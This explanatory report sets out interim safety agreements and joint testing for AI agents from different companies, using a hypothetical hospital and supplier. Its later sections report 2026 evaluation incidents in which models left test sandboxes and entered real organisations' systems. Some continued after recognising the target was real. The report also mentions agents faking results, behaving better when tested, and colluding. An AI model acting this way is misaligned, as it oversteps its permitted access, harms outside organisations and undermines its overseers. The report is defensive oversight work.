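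Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department in advance for a business review letter on whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had given a shareholder advisory firm in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). So the department may withdraw a letter even after decades, without much warning. A letter also doesn't prevent a private company or a state from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standards work, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial.

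Developers disagree about whether they need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Amodei wants a narrow one, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two positions may be compatible, because those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

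A much narrower bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect exchanges of information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg's source said the measure had been added to the annual defence bill, but Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, thought AI legislation was unlikely before the end of the year. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should get special protection. Partners should assume that no exemption exists.

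### Stopgaps that suit the incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use safety rules to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised the same worry about Amodei's waiver.

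An interim standard between private companies can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Suppose compliance costs $200,000 a year regardless of company size. A lender that handles 400 applications a day pays about $1.37 per application, while a newcomer that handles 20 a day pays about $27. The larger lender may sincerely think the rule is necessary and still feel little urgency to find a cheaper one.

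The problem gets worse with time because companies build software around the rule, train staff in it and write it into other contracts, so every replacement looks more expensive than the last. Faveri and colleagues describe a dilemma for rule-writers, in which copying existing rules keeps the overall set of rules simple but "further ingrains" them. A lender and the company behind an AI assistant that borrow a large developer's procedure for one year may find after three years that their own suppliers expect it.

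The usual reply is an expiry clause, which changes who benefits from a deadlock. Without one, a company that likes the interim rule can keep it by refusing to agree to a replacement. With one, the rule ends unless everyone agrees to renew it, so that company has to offer the others something to keep it. The partners can also scale some duties to company size, for example by letting a newcomer use another partner's test environment instead of building its own.

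When an interim standard is due to expire, a company that would prefer no rule at all can refuse to renew it and wait for the deadline, even while the companies' agents are still passing unfinished loan applications to one another. A few protections, such as the right to stop a faulty agent and the duty to keep records, therefore need to stay in force after the rest of the standard expires, until the last application is complete.

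## Writing the interim agreement

The right to stop a faulty agent and the duty to keep records can outlast an interim standard only if the parties have written them precisely enough to use. For example, a hypothetical hospital runs two agents. Developer A's agent schedules operations, and developer B's agent reads the schedule and orders supplies. A medical supplier's agent, from developer C, accepts the orders and passes them to the warehouse. Together the three agents handle 400 orders in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour.

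The hospital and the supplier sign the agreement but the developers don't, so each signatory has to get what it needs from its developers through its own contracts with them. The hospital and the supplier have already mapped their hazards and compared the developers' safety frameworks. They now have to decide whose requirement applies when requirements differ, and then write the clauses.

### Four precedence rules

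A precedence rule decides which requirement applies when the parties' requirements differ.

| Rule | How it works | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest applies | The most demanding requirement binds everyone | Limits on a single scale, such as spending or response time | Costs can rise with every new partner, and some requirements have no order of strictness |
| Lead party's rule | Everyone follows one party's procedures | One party runs most of the process, or two procedures can't run side by side | The lead's procedures may omit the worst shared hazards |
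| Meet or exceed | Each party keeps its own rules if they achieve a stated outcome | Capable parties with different systems | Someone has to judge whether each party achieves the outcome |
| Common core with annexes | A short shared text binds everyone, and annexes hold each party's own rules | Several parties under different laws | Annexes can grow until they contradict the core |

A rule that the strictest standard applies needs almost no negotiation. If the hospital wants a person to approve orders above $10,000 and the supplier wants approval for orders above $2,000, the limit is $2,000. But the hospital employs the reviewers, so it would pay for a safeguard the supplier chose. A third partner could lower the limit again but never raise it. The rule works better for prohibitions, which are less expensive to combine.

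The offshore oil industry has long experience with the lead-party rule. An oil company typically hires a contractor to drill, and each has its own safety management system, so the two write a short bridging document that specifies which system governs what. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examines the bridging document that BP and its contractor Transocean used on the Deepwater Horizon rig, where a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010.

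BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean's system would govern drilling, with BP's additions in a bridging document. A Transocean safety manager explained that "we can't run both systems onboard one vessel", which is a sensible reason to choose a lead. But the core of the five-page bridging document covered only six topics: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. Five of these were mainly about accidents to individual workers. The document didn't cover process safety, which at a well includes keeping oil and gas under control, so it left out the kind of accident that destroyed the rig.

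BP had material for a better bridging document. In 2008 its drilling managers saw a proposed table that showed whether BP or its contractors were responsible for each barrier against a major accident, but BP didn't put it into practice. A September 2009 contract amendment required formal risk assessments, but only from September 2010, five months after the blowout. The board describes many other failures at Macondo, so a better bridging document might not have prevented the accident. Still, the hospital and the supplier can avoid the same gap by checking their draft against their hazard map, starting with the hazards that could injure a patient.

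Other companies had the same weakness. North Sea regulators carried out eleven rig audits in five countries in 2012 and 2013. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they found that bridging documents left roles unclear and that the people directly affected hadn't checked the contents well enough. The hospital's buyers and the supplier's warehouse managers should therefore read the draft before their directors sign it.

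The International Space Station offers a precedent for meet or exceed. Under NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), the arrangement works in four steps:

1. NASA sets overall safety requirements, working with the European Space Agency (ESA) and the other partners.
2. Each partner writes detailed requirements for its own equipment, which must "meet or exceed" the overall ones.
3. Each partner certifies that its equipment complies, and gives the others the safety information they need for their reviews.
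4. NASA certifies that the whole station is safe.

The fourth step covers hazards that arise only when the parts work together. A company that copies "meet or exceed" without appointing someone to assess the combined system would lose much of the protection. Crews have lived on the station since 2000, but nobody can tell how much of its safety record is due to this rule. NASA also had more authority over the programme than most companies have over a partner.

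US offshore regulation is structured similarly. *What must I include in my SEMS program?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each operator to document its own safety and environmental management system and sets minimum criteria for subjects such as hazard analysis, operating procedures and managing changes. The hospital and the supplier could likewise agree that their agents must stop fully within five minutes, with each using its own method. The hospital could revoke its agent's access while the supplier freezes its order queue.

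Military training provides an example of a small common core. In a white paper on multinational operations, the U.S. Army reports that its training command in Germany asks each partner country to identify its equipment, its networks and the information they carry, rather than forcing it to use American doctrine. During one exercise, British radars and Dutch howitzers couldn't exchange data with a regiment's fire-control system, so staff took target reports by voice and typed them in. The delays led to several simulated friendly-fire incidents. The Army's remedy was a software interface that connects the countries' systems. The white paper gives no results from after the change, but the design is useful because each country can keep its own system and share only the interface.

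The hospital and the supplier would probably do best with a core agreement and a separate annex for each party, since they work under different laws and neither can run the other's business. Each party may use its annex to tighten the core limits on its own agent, at its own expense, but may not loosen them.

### When one party must keep a record and the other must delete it

The hospital and the supplier share an order log, and each holds a copy. Suppose the hospital must keep logs for 180 days, while the supplier must delete personal content after 30. Neither requirement is stricter, because one protects accountability and the other protects privacy, and no single retention period satisfies both. A lead-party rule would set a period but leave the other party in breach of its duty.

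The parties can meet both duties by dividing the entry. To find out why 20,000 gloves arrived, an investigator needs the history of the order but not the name of a patient.

| Action record, which both keep for 180 days | Personal content, which both delete from the log after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Order number and time | Patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis |
| Agent, model version and version of its instructions | Free text in messages |
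| Product code, quantity and price | Approver's name |
| Approver's role and decision | The list that links placeholder codes to patients |

Keeping the personal content from the supplier altogether is better still. Reid and colleagues describe a control in which the sending agent works only with placeholder codes. Separate software holds the real values and inserts only those that the recipient is allowed to see. Most orders would need no real values, though an order for a made-to-measure implant might.

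Even with names removed, a rare implant and an operation date may be enough to identify the patient, so a privacy lawyer should check the remaining fields. An investigator who needs the text of a message has to extract the relevant facts before day 30 or find a legal basis for keeping the text longer. The hospital keeps the patient's medical record separately, under its own rules.

Without the logging clause, each company could account for its own agent but neither could reconstruct what happened to the order. A vague clause such as "Each party will keep adequate records" would let the companies use different order numbers and unsynchronised clocks. The agent protocols won't fill the gap, since Kang and Diponegoro examined five and found at best partial support for auditing. The clause therefore has to name the fields to be logged and require one order number across all three agents.

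Reid and colleagues also suggest that each party sign its own entries cryptographically. A signature shows that the company vouched for the entry and would reveal any later alteration, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

### What the agents may do, and when a person decides

After Macondo, the American Petroleum Institute published guidance on aligning the oil company's system with the contractor's. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the guidance a step forward but notes that it uses "should" throughout, so companies can decide whether to comply. The hospital's agreement should use "must" and give a number wherever speed or money matters.

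**Shared vocabulary.** An annex should define each field, unit and order status, including "accepted", "urgent" and "cancelled". If "box" means 100 gloves to the hospital's agent and a carton of ten such boxes to the supplier's, an order for 20 boxes brings 20,000 gloves instead of 2,000. Agreeing to use "standard industry terms" wouldn't prevent this, because both meanings may be standard. The U.S. Army describes a similar problem in the Philippines, where mortar rounds from Pakistan, South Korea and Serbia needed different elevation settings to hit the same target. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents also issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit. If the hospital's agent confirms 2,000 single gloves and the supplier's confirms 20,000, the software can block the order.

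**Permitted actions.** The next clause keeps an agent from making commitments that nobody authorised, such as the procurement agent signing up for a monthly delivery or the supplier's agent substituting a cheaper product. A usable version lists each agent's permitted actions and forbids all others, because a requirement to "act within their authority" doesn't specify what that authority is. It also requires each agent to check its authority again just before it commits, in case, for example, the hospital has reduced its spending limit.

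The list should also cover indirect effects. If the supplier's agent reports a late delivery, the hospital's scheduling agent might move an operation to another day. The supplier has no authority over surgery, but its message would have changed a patient's treatment. The clause could let the scheduling agent propose a new date, which hospital staff would have to confirm.

**Human approval.** Another common wording is "appropriate human oversight of significant orders", which each company could interpret differently. The companies have to choose a threshold above which orders need human approval. They can estimate the review time each threshold would require by multiplying the number of orders above it by the time per review, for example ten minutes.

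| Approval required above | Share of orders | Orders a day | Reviewer time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 12% | 48 | 8 hours |
| $10,000 | 3% | 12 | 2 hours |

The lower threshold would fill one reviewer's entire day. If ten orders arrived together, the last would wait more than an hour and a half, and the reviewer would be under pressure to approve the rest quickly. The higher threshold lets another 36 orders a day through without review, each worth up to $10,000.

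Price is also a poor guide to medical risk. A $40 order for the wrong strength of a drug could do more harm than a $15,000 order for surplus beds. The hospital could set the review threshold at $10,000 and also review urgent orders and a short list of high-risk items, such as implants and controlled drugs. If that added 12 orders a day, the reviewer would need four hours in total, which would still leave time for busy periods.

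The clause should also count orders for the same item on the same day together. Otherwise an agent could avoid the threshold by splitting a $12,000 purchase into two orders of $6,000, perhaps only because the items were in different warehouses. And if the reviewer doesn't respond, the clause should require the agent to hold the order rather than treat silence as consent.

### Stopping the agents

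A clause on authority to stop the service keeps a known fault from continuing while people look for someone who can end it. "Either party may suspend the service where appropriate" leaves unclear who may act, how, and how quickly. At 50 orders an hour, about four more orders go through if stopping takes five minutes, and 50 if it takes an hour. Stopping can easily take an hour if the hospital has to find the supplier's duty manager, who then has to find an engineer.

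US law has two very different models for stopping work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, offshore operators must give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Stop-work orders* covers government contracts that may need to pause, for example because of an engineering breakthrough. These orders generally suspend work until the government reaches a decision, and someone above the contracting officer must approve them. That procedure suits a budget decision, but if a hospital used it for emergencies, the wrong drugs could leave the warehouse before a director approved the stop.

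To work between companies, the offshore rule has to protect the company as well as the employee. If the supplier owed compensation for every late delivery, its staff would hesitate to stop the agents even when they were allowed to. The agreement should therefore rule out claims for delays caused by a stop made in good faith.

Stopping the agents can also harm patients, because someone may need the supplies that afternoon. Staff have to be able to place urgent orders by telephone, and both companies should agree before the agents restart. On the space station, the partners consult in an emergency that has no prepared procedure, and NASA decides if they can't agree in time. One partner needs that authority because a station in orbit may have no safe way to wait. The hospital can order by telephone while the agents are stopped, so it is enough that either company can stop them.

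The five minutes start when someone decides to stop. If a fault has gone unnoticed for two hours, up to 100 orders have already gone through.

### Model changes and incident reports

A clause on model changes keeps one party's update from invalidating another's test results. If the clause covers only "material changes", developer C may regard a routine update as immaterial, and the supplier may agree. A better clause covers every change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. Under the agreement between NASA and ESA, a space station partner that wants to add capability must notify all the others first and get the consent of NASA and of any partner whose equipment or transport system the addition would affect.

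The hospital and the supplier could require ten working days' notice of planned changes and same-day notice of urgent security fixes. The supplier can't give notice of changes it hasn't been told about, so it should ask developer C to keep the model version fixed between announced updates. For two working days after any change, the approval threshold could drop to $2,000. A person would then review four times the usual value of orders, which would add at most six reviewer hours a day.

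A clause on incident reports helps each company learn of a fault before it causes a second accident. "Serious incidents will be reported promptly" is too vague, because the companies may judge seriousness differently. The supplier might consider a missing box of clips trivial even though the hospital needs it for an operation. The clause can instead set the deadline by the fault's possible effect: one hour if it could affect a patient within the next day, and one working day otherwise.

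The BP–Transocean document required investigations of serious incidents to find root causes and corrective actions within 30 days. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the value of incident reports depends on whether the recipient learns from them or merely counts them. Each company should therefore name a person who must reply to every report, either deciding to change something or explaining why not.

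The clause should also limit how the recipient may use a report. The space station partners may keep their data confidential unless it is needed for safe operation, in which case the others may use it only for safety. Under the same terms, the supplier could disclose a stock-control fault without worrying that the hospital's buyers would use it to negotiate prices.

### Disputes, reversal and liability

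When an order goes wrong, each company may believe that its agent followed the rules. A promise to "resolve disputes in good faith" gives them no way to decide who is right or what happens to the goods in the meantime. Reid and colleagues recommend that agreements name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and specify which reading of a disputed term prevails. The hospital's agreement could treat the definitions in the shared vocabulary as decisive, even if an agent understood a word differently.

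Under the space station agreement, designated officials try to resolve a dispute first, then the heads of the agencies, and after that the partners turn to the treaty behind the agreement. Decisions generally stay in effect during the dispute, so an argument about interpretation doesn't halt the station. The hospital's process has to be much faster. Duty managers have an hour to resolve a dispute, and operations directors then have two working days before an outside arbitrator takes over.

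Orders are easiest to reverse before the goods leave the warehouse. Reid and colleagues call the delay this requires a clearance period. If the supplier holds ordinary orders for two hours, the hospital can cancel up to 100 recent orders without returning any goods. After dispatch, some products, such as drugs that must stay refrigerated, cannot be resold. Urgent orders can skip the hold because a person has already approved them.

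The liability clause determines who pays for a loss. The wording "Each party is responsible for its own agents" does not cover a case where every agent followed its instructions and a $30,000 shipment still spoiled. The two parties could agree that whoever breached the agreement pays, and that if neither or both did, they split the loss equally, which would be $15,000 each for this shipment.

The space station partners use a cross-waiver, under which each gives up most claims against the others for damage to its own property. This avoids expensive lawsuits between partners that all accept the dangers of spaceflight. A hospital and a supplier could use a limited version, in which each bears its own losses up to $5,000 per incident. A full waiver would remove much of the supplier's financial reason to prevent errors. The hospital and supplier also can't waive the rights of an injured patient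 who hasn't signed the agreement. They can only agree on which of them reimburses the other.

The wording of safety promises can create liability. IADC's *Bridging Documents* (2015), a set of slides from the drilling contractors' trade association, warns that contractual promises affect the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. A supplier that promises "the highest standards of safety" may be held to more than the law would otherwise require and still not know what to do differently. A promise to hold orders for two hours is safer for the supplier and more useful to the hospital.

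IADC also recommends using a clear hierarchy and simple defined terms, and avoiding incorporation, presumably of other documents. A company that adopts a whole outside code by reference may take on duties that none of its staff have read.

### Joining, leaving and expiry

An entry clause can keep an untested agent out of the process if it sets conditions for joining. The wording "New parties may join by mutual consent" only establishes who has to agree. The space station partners had to approve a common code of conduct before they could provide crew, and the hospital could set similar conditions for a second supplier. The newcomer would sign the core, fill in its annexes and pass a joint test. For its first month, a person would have to approve every order above $2,000.

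The exit clause protects orders that are still open when a company leaves. It requires thirty days' notice because "reasonable notice" could mean a week to the supplier and a year to the hospital, which has to find a replacement. A hospital with only one source for some items may need longer. The departing company also has to complete or cancel its open orders, and the other company must revoke the departing agent's access once the last order closes.

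The parties shouldn't use a stop to leave the agreement without giving formal notice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids officials to issue a stop-work order in place of a termination notice once they have decided to terminate. If a stop lasts more than five working days, the hospital's agreement could require both directors to meet and choose between a repair plan and formal notice.

An expiry clause prevents temporary rules from staying in force through neglect. The bridging document for the Deepwater Horizon dated from September 2008, 19 months before the blowout. It called for a steering team to meet quarterly and resolve gaps, but set no date for forming the team. In February 2010, a team commissioned by BP concluded that most of BP's bridging documents with contractors were outdated or poorly understood.

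"This agreement applies until a suitable standard becomes available" has the same weakness, because the parties can disagree indefinitely about what is suitable. The hospital and the supplier need a fixed end date, with an earlier end if a named body publishes a standard. In the space station agreement, the United States and its European partners agreed to follow the underlying treaty as far as their domestic laws allowed until it formally took effect. If it hadn't taken effect two years after signature, NASA and ESA had to consider what to do. Unlike an expiry date, this kind of review doesn't end the interim rules if the parties fail to agree.

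A sudden end could leave the hospital without supplies, so the parties should decide on renewal 60 days before the agreement expires. If they don't renew, the agents stop taking new orders and staff go back to ordering by telephone. Some clauses have to stay in force after the agreement ends. For example, if the last order closes on 31 December 2027, the parties must keep its action record until 28 June 2028.

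### The finished agreement

The hypothetical hospital and supplier could put the core on one page and leave the details to four annexes.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Parties | The hospital answers for its scheduling and procurement agents. The supplier answers for its ordering agent. |
| Precedence | The law comes first, then this page, then the annexes. An annex may tighten a limit for its owner's agent but may not loosen one. If legal duties conflict, the agents must not take the affected action until the parties can meet both duties. |
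| Vocabulary | Annex A defines every field, unit and order status. Both agents must confirm the product, the number of single items and the total price before they commit. |
| Permitted actions | Annex B lists what each agent may do. Agents must do nothing else and must recheck their authority before each commitment. |
| Human approval | A hospital buyer must approve every order above $10,000, every urgent order and every item in Annex C. Same-day orders for one item count together. Without a reply, the order waits. |
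| Logging | Both parties must record every action under one order number, sign their entries and keep them for 180 days without personal content. They must delete personal content from the log after 30 days. |
| Stopping | Any employee on duty at either party may stop the agents. The stop must take effect within five minutes. Both duty managers must agree to restart. Neither party may punish an employee or claim for delay after a stop in good faith. Staff take urgent orders by telephone. |
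| Model changes | Each party must give ten working days' notice of a change to its agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions, or same-day notice of an urgent security fix. The approval limit is $2,000 for the next two working days. |
| Incidents | Each party must report a fault within one hour if it could affect a patient within a day, and otherwise within one working day. The recipient may use the report only for safety and to settle losses. The parties must agree on causes and repairs within 30 days. |
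| Disputes and reversal | The supplier must hold non-urgent orders for two hours, during which the hospital may cancel. Duty managers have one hour to settle a dispute and directors have two working days. The arbitrator named in Annex D then decides. |
| Liability | Each party bears its own losses up to $5,000 per incident. Above that, the party in breach pays. If neither or both are in breach, they share the loss equally. These terms don't limit a patient's rights. |
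| Entry and exit | A new party must sign this page, complete its annexes and pass a joint test. Its approval limit is $2,000 for the first month. A party may leave on 30 days' notice and must complete or cancel its open orders. |
| Expiry | The agreement ends on 31 December 2027, or 60 days after the body named in Annex D publishes a standard for joint ordering agents, if that is earlier. Renewal needs both signatures. The stopping clause lasts until the last order closes, the logging clause for 180 days after that, and the dispute and liability clauses until the parties have settled all claims. |

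## Testing compliance and handling incidents across companies

The hospital and the supplier have promised in writing that their three agents will stop within five minutes, recheck their authority before each order and use the same definition of "box". Before the first live order, both organizations need evidence that the agents do all this when working together. They also have to keep checking after that, because the developers will keep changing the models.

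### What testing each agent alone would miss

Each company can learn a lot by testing its own agent. The supplier can check that its agent rejects an order with no product code, and the hospital can check that its procurement agent obeys a spending limit. But neither can test the other's agent, a problem Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap.

Some faults appear only when the agents interact. Suppose the supplier's agent warns that gloves are running low, and the hospital has told its agent to build a reserve whenever stock is short. The hospital's agent orders 5,000 extra gloves, which lowers the supplier's stock further and triggers another warning and another reserve order. Each agent would pass a separate test, since it is sensible to warn about low stock and to build a reserve as a precaution. Timing can cause similar faults. If the hospital cancels an order just as the supplier's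 agent releases it, each company's log will show a correct action.

A company whose partners won't join a test has to simulate their agents, for example with copies of its own. But the copies all work for the same owner, and according to Reid and colleagues, tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when the parties have different goals. A hospital that simulates its supplier's agent this way would probably never see it overstate a shortage to get a better price.

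### How to build a joint test

The hospital and the supplier could work in this order:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each company proposes some from the hazard map. An outsider adds a few that neither company sees beforehand, so that nobody can tune an agent to them.
2. **Build a shared environment.** It needs a copy of the order system, a simulated warehouse and invented patients. Each company can run its agent on its own servers and connect it to the test, so neither has to hand over its instructions. The agents need the same model versions, tools and permissions as in live service.
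3. **Seal the environment.** Before every session, a named person checks that nothing in it can reach the live order system or the internet, apart from the connections the agents need to run.
4. **Set pass criteria.** Both companies sign them before the first run.
5. **Run the scenarios.** Both companies receive the complete results, including the failures.

| Scenario | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
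| One agent gets a product list with the wrong meaning of "box" | The software blocks every mismatched order before either agent commits |
| The hospital cuts the spending limit during a negotiation | No order exceeds the new limit |
| The supplier's stock falls by half | Total orders stay within what the planned operations need |
| No buyer answers an approval request | The order waits and staff get an alert |
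| An employee stops the agents at a time the duty managers don't know beforehand | All three agents stop within five minutes, and staff can place an urgent order by telephone |
| One agent is working for an attacker | No unauthorised order leaves the simulated warehouse, no patient data leaves the hospital, and staff notice within 30 minutes |

The companies should sign the criteria early because a failed test usually comes shortly before launch, when each company has a reason to call the failure minor.

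The criteria also need to state how many test orders must run without failure. If each order fails independently with probability *f*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *f* is below 1%, the companies need 299 clean runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That takes about six hours at the live pace of 50 orders an hour. But a 1% failure rate would still mean four bad orders a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 60 hours, so the companies might require this only for faults that could hurt a patient. The runs have to vary in product, quantity and timing, because repeating one order would prove little. After a failure, the companies repair the fault and restart the count.

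For the last scenario, the testers deliberately compromise one agent. They can give it hostile instructions, or a security specialist can take the place of its model and try to get past its limits, which Reid and colleagues call containment testing. The testers should compromise each of the three agents in turn, because each can do different damage. A compromised scheduling agent could create demand for operations that don't exist, while a compromised supplier's agent could confirm orders it never passes on. Only the testers should know which agent they have compromised and when. Otherwise the exercise measures how well staff respond to a fault they expect, not how long they would take to notice one. At 50 orders an hour, a 30-minute delay lets through up to 25 orders.

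### Retesting after a change

The companies should retest after every change the agreement requires them to announce. A new model version or a new partner requires the full test, which fits within the agreement's ten working days' notice. Running the full test for every edited instruction would be too slow, so they also need a shorter test, perhaps ten runs of each scenario. After an urgent security fix, the companies can run the shorter test the same day and keep the approval limit at $2,000 until the agents pass.

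Running the short set every week is also worthwhile, even when nobody has announced a change. If an agent that always passed starts to fail, its developer may have updated the model without telling anyone.

No joint test can prove that the agents will behave the same way in live service. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results vary more as a test widens from one model to a system and then to several agents. Some models also recognise tests and may behave better in them. The hospital can look for this by replaying a sample of live orders in the test environment and comparing what the agents do there with what they did live.

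### Cross-developer tests since 2025

Shared test environments for agents with different owners are still at the research stage, so the best precedents are mostly tests of one developer's models at a time.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They first had to agree on access, which included relaxing some of the models' usual safeguards. They didn't agree on common scenarios or a common scale. Anthropic mostly placed models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse or undermine oversight. OpenAI examined jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming, and whether models put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's.

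Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which result is better depends on the use. A procurement agent that declined 70% of difficult orders would make few mistakes but would leave operating theatres without supplies, so the hospital's pass criteria should limit both wrong orders and refusals.

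The exercise showed that rivals can open their models to each other's testers. It is less useful for comparing the models, because each company knew its own much better than the other's and neither aimed for an exact ranking. It also didn't test a Claude agent and a GPT agent working together on a task.

Government institutes have gone further towards common methods. In July 2025, an international network of these institutes held its third joint testing exercise, which focused on agents. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led tests on cybersecurity. Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The participants used the same tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on how to test rather than on which model scored best. That was sensible, because a score can change with how many attempts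 an agent gets, how a task is translated, and whether a person or another model judges the answer. The hospital and the supplier have to agree on these details before they can interpret a failure.

A newer exercise used one evaluator for several developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or leaving a test environment. These are only the known cases, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. But a single evaluator could at least put similar questions to all four companies. Two businesses that don't trust each other's methods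 may find it easier to hire one tester than to agree on how to test each other.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In 2026, several tests meant to measure danger caused harm when models from four developers entered the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. In these exercises, a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. All four developers had used the same security-testing contractor, Irregular, which is based in Tel Aviv.

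| Developer | What its models did | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's | Late July, by Irregular's account | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 entered one organisation's systems | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
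| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs and found six that had affected outsiders. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

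Irregular ran the test environments and had the most direct control over containment. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available. It blamed a lapse in human oversight, according to Johnson (2026) in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Meta's spokesperson also attributed Meta's case to Irregular's misconfiguration, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

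The developers had responsibilities too, because a developer that hires someone to run a test still decides which model to test and under what conditions. In this case, they chose to test their models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, and accepts that either company could have checked this. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company monitored its models and who could authorise a test with weaker safeguards.

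*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that they had different expectations for evaluations that typically used the internet. If so, this was the same kind of misunderstanding as the one over the hospital's "box".

Google disclosed its case last. It contacted the three affected companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the case publicly because the models had done no damage. About seven weeks passed between Irregular's notice and Google's confirmation. The affected companies could protect themselves during that time, but other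 firms that used or ran similar tests did not have this warning.

Two related cases had different causes. The Irish Times also connects Irregular with the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI says the breach happened during an internal evaluation, when its models broke out through previously unknown flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Checking that a test environment has no internet connection would have helped in the Irregular cases but not in the institute's. To guard against unknown flaws, a test needs further layers of protection, such as a monitor that can end a run.

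Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026), so the count may not be final. Another evaluator, METR (2026), made an initial scan of its own evaluations in August and found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

### What a written standard would have changed

A clause that only required "isolated test environments" would probably have changed nothing, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed they had them. The agreement needed to define isolation, name the person who tests it before each run and require a signed record of the result. Anthropic thinks careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

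A list of permitted systems, like the one in the hospital's agreement, would also have helped, but only if the network enforced it. Written instructions gave little protection. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but then convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, and Google reports that Gemini did the same. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases can't establish that newer models behave better. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's judgement to make up for an open connection.

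Assigning someone to read the logs would probably have helped most. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. He considered the company's first reply insufficient. A weekly review might have caught the April incident within days and prevented the later ones, provided the reviewer understood what the log showed.

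A deadline for notices would have made less difference. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the affected organisations on the Monday, which would meet a limit of one working day but miss a one-hour limit by almost three days. The incidents had gone unnoticed for much longer than that, and a deadline can't start until someone notices the fault. The hospital's agreement also has a gap, because it requires the two companies to inform only each other. It should add: "If an agent enters a system that belongs to anyone else, its company must tell the owner within one hour of finding out."

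An agreement could also have given each customer a right to learn about faults discovered later. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* traces the incidents to one faulty scenario and recommends keeping a "receipt" for every evaluation that records which version ran, its configuration, who approved it and what had changed. After finding the fault, Irregular could have used these receipts to look up which customers' runs had used the same settings.

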